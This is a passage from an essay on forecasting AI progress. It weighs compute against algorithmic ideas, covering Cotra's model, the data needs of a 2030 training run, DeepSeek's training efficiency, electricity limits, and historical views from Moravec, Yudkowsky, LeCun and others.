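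Cotra's compute requirement assumes 2020 methods, which already included the transformer, so rates of algorithmic progress measured from older designs could make the requirement fall too quickly in her model. The correction may be smaller than this example suggests, because Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute.

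### Data, experiments and electricity

Current growth implies a training run of 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for that budget would have about 45 trillion parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens. That is roughly 60 times as much text as Meta used for the small Llama 3 model. Developers who can't find that much good text would have to repeat their data, train on video, generate text with other models, or devote more of the compute to reinforcement learning.

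Each of these options requires new methods, so money alone won't remove the constraint. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score a model's attempts, which developers still lack for long scientific projects. Karnofsky worried that this obstacle might be prohibitive. The assumption that everything else follows compute is therefore safest for work that a computer can check.

The need for experiments limits progress, and experiments require compute. If some of the best improvements look useless or harmful in small models, researchers can't recognise them without large test runs. Carl Shulman, a researcher who defended Cotra's approach, argued that new methods usually appear once researchers have enough compute to try them. He noted that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also found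 that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement of language models between 2012 and 2023.

AI developers can make progress even with scarce compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of processor time. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million hours on better processors. Sanderson and colleagues take this elevenfold difference as a sign that better methods can partly make up for limited hardware. However, the two models differed in other ways, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

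Electricity probably won't stop the growth of training runs before 2030, according to the Epoch AI estimates discussed earlier, but it could soon afterwards. If many algorithmic gains depend on larger runs, a power shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, so forecasts that assume fast algorithmic progress after 2030 could be too early for both reasons. For the next few years, data and training environments seem to limit progress most on work that is hard to check, and compute seems to limit it most on everything else.

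### Too little compute or too few ideas?

Yudkowsky's view implies that early AI was weak because researchers had too little compute to make up for how little they knew. He thinks that in 1960, a person with an unlimited computer could have produced AGI by rerunning evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations, and that someone with a textbook from the far future might manage it on a 1995 home computer.

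Karnofsky's argument requires only that compute was too scarce for strong AI by any method people were likely to find. Moravec made the stronger claim that hardware determined how fast AI progressed. LeCun attributes much of the early weakness of neural networks to hardware, but he thinks language models fall short today because of missing ideas. Marcus gives ideas more weight in both periods, since he thinks the field still hasn't properly combined learning with explicit rules.

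The experiments on small models support Moravec on one point. A 1 MIPS computer running continuously from 1960 to 1990 would have executed about 10^15 instructions. At roughly that scale, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of eight. The transformer design would therefore have helped researchers in 1975 very little, and they could not have seen that it was worth keeping.

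But the comparison starts from the LSTM, which came out of decades of work on training networks by gradient descent. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s also lacked that work, and a faster machine alone wouldn't have supplied it. McCarthy's objection still applies. If speed had been the only problem, somebody could have demonstrated a vision program that worked but ran slowly. Early researchers lacked both compute and ideas, and the shortage of compute made the ideas harder to find.
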